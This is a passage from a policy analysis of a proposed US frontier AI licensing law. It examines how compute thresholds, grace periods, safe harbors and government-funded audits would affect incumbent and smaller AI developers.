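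Supporters of exemptions can correctly reply that B would have owed the same duties from its first large run under a compute-only license, so the exemption only delays them by some years. But the duties would still begin just as B became big enough to threaten A, which is a good argument for phasing them in through several small steps instead of one large one.

### Thresholds that move

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, decide whether to raise them and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published.

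Regular increases could keep a threshold from covering ever less expensive training runs as compute prices fall. Suppose the Under Secretary wants the threshold set at a training run costing $139 million, the price of 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, and the cost of compute halves every two years. Each review would then have to double the threshold. Because of the 180-day delay, a run at the new threshold would cost $117 million when it took effect and $58 million when the next one replaced it. Without increases, the cost of a run at the threshold would keep falling.

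The 180-day notice is odd because it only delays relief. Notice normally protects companies from sudden new burdens, but these changes can only remove burdens. The ban on lowering the threshold is easier to defend. Decentralized-AI advocates fear that a later government would lower a threshold to cover groups it dislikes, and under this bill that would require a new act of Congress.

The Under Secretary's power to update the thresholds matters less here than it would under a compute-only license. If the thresholds were never raised, cheaper compute would mostly add developers to the lowest tier, and the financial tests would keep them out of the higher ones.

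Lawmakers could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is the source of the projection cited earlier of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also projects how many models would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. The median stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. A licensing office could plan its staffing around that number, and small developers would stay exempt however cheap compute became.

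Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large the largest training run is. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run, Grok 4, would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is lower than the present American threshold. If one of the leaders has secretly used a site like New Carlisle for 100 days, a tenth of that run would be about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the threshold in advance, or a developer couldn't tell whether it needed a license.

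A relative threshold also rests on the assumption that a model becomes safe when someone builds a bigger one. If the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, a run of today's record size would be exempt after 18 months, even though better algorithms would by then make it produce a more capable model. Each record run by the leaders would raise the threshold for everyone else and release some followers from oversight, which is good for competition but hard to justify on safety grounds.

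### A dangerous model from a small developer

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, even though cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it. At the rates of algorithmic progress Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP in two years using between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to consider both trends and to set thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. However, the Under Secretary has no power to include a model below 10^26 FLOP, even if it presents that risk.

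If C trained a dangerous model with more than 10^26 FLOP, an emergency order could at least stop C from distributing it further. But the bill would require no report and allow no emergency order if an efficient developer trained such a model with 10^25 FLOP.

States couldn't easily fill that gap, because the bill's limits on state laws would protect every AI developer, not just those above the threshold. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

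Being outside the bill might also disadvantage small developers, because its limits on emergency restrictions would protect only models above the threshold. Federal officials could still restrict smaller models using any other powers they had. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in June 2026 the government used an export-control directive to block non-citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

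The European Commission can designate a smaller model for stricter rules, which is fast but gives officials another way to single out a challenger. An early version of California's SB 53 had a slower procedure. If the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the legislature would have received a proposal and decided whether to extend the law to them. Legislators dropped the clause before passage.

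According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous 12 months. The bill would therefore apply to an efficient model from a developer with a large total compute budget, but not to a startup that trained only one such model. As of June 2026, the bill was not close to passing.

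Some proposals would eventually replace compute as the trigger. ARI wants regulators to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and move to a definition based on what models can do. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for changing the metric as well as the threshold's value, and *Certified Safe* recommends research into better ways to filter out safe models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them. Government testing could weaken that incentive, but officials would have to test models from developers that the law doesn't yet cover.

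### More time, safe harbors and public testing

A grace period gives a new developer time to prepare while it keeps selling. The FRONTIER Act allows 90 days after a developer first enters a higher tier, but developers already in a tier when the bill becomes law get a year for the framework, the first audit and registration. Incumbents would therefore have about four times as long as later challengers. The Future Society estimates that internal evaluation alone would take three months, so B would have to hire staff before it knew when it would cross the threshold.

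Giving every newcomer a year before requiring an outside audit would remove that disadvantage, but B could release several models in that time. B would still have to submit model reports and incident reports and would still be subject to emergency orders, which would reduce the gap in oversight.

More time doesn't help C with a duty it can never meet, such as recalling published weights, but a safe harbor could. A developer that tested its model with the safeguards removed, shared the results and passed would not have to monitor strangers, recall their copies or answer for their modifications. C could still take down its own download page and report incidents. But if the test missed a dangerous ability, the government would already have given up the right to demand more, and the copies would stay in circulation.

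Existing versions of the idea would do little for C. The EU's open-source exemption removes a cheap documentation duty but stops applying at the point where the expensive duties begin. The Manhattan Institute's proposed safe harbor covers antitrust law, not safety duties.

Publicly funded testing would reduce developers' fixed costs. ARI wants government examiners to do all the checking at first, partly because no healthy market for private verification exists. If taxpayers paid for the audits, the high estimate of C's costs would fall from $22 million to $7 million, or from 7.3 to 2.3 percent of its budget. At $5 million a year for each continuous audit, auditing ten developers would cost the government $50 million a year. Auditing 85, the number that the median forecast for 2030 implies would cross the threshold, would cost $425 million a year.

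ARI expects the government to run short of capacity as more developers come under the rules, and would then bring in accredited private verifiers. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each developer in each of five risk areas, which could mean ten examinations. Even at the lowest audit price range, $300,000 to $600,000, ten would cost $3 million to $6 million a round. If developers had to pay, the plan would be cheap for challengers at first but expensive later.

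Public testing also wouldn't shorten delays and could lengthen them, because every developer would depend on one office. If officials and a developer disagree about whether a safety measure is adequate, ARI would halt development or deployment until they settle the dispute. B would then face another wait of unknown length. A fixed deadline for the decision would cost the government very little and would probably help B more than free audits would.
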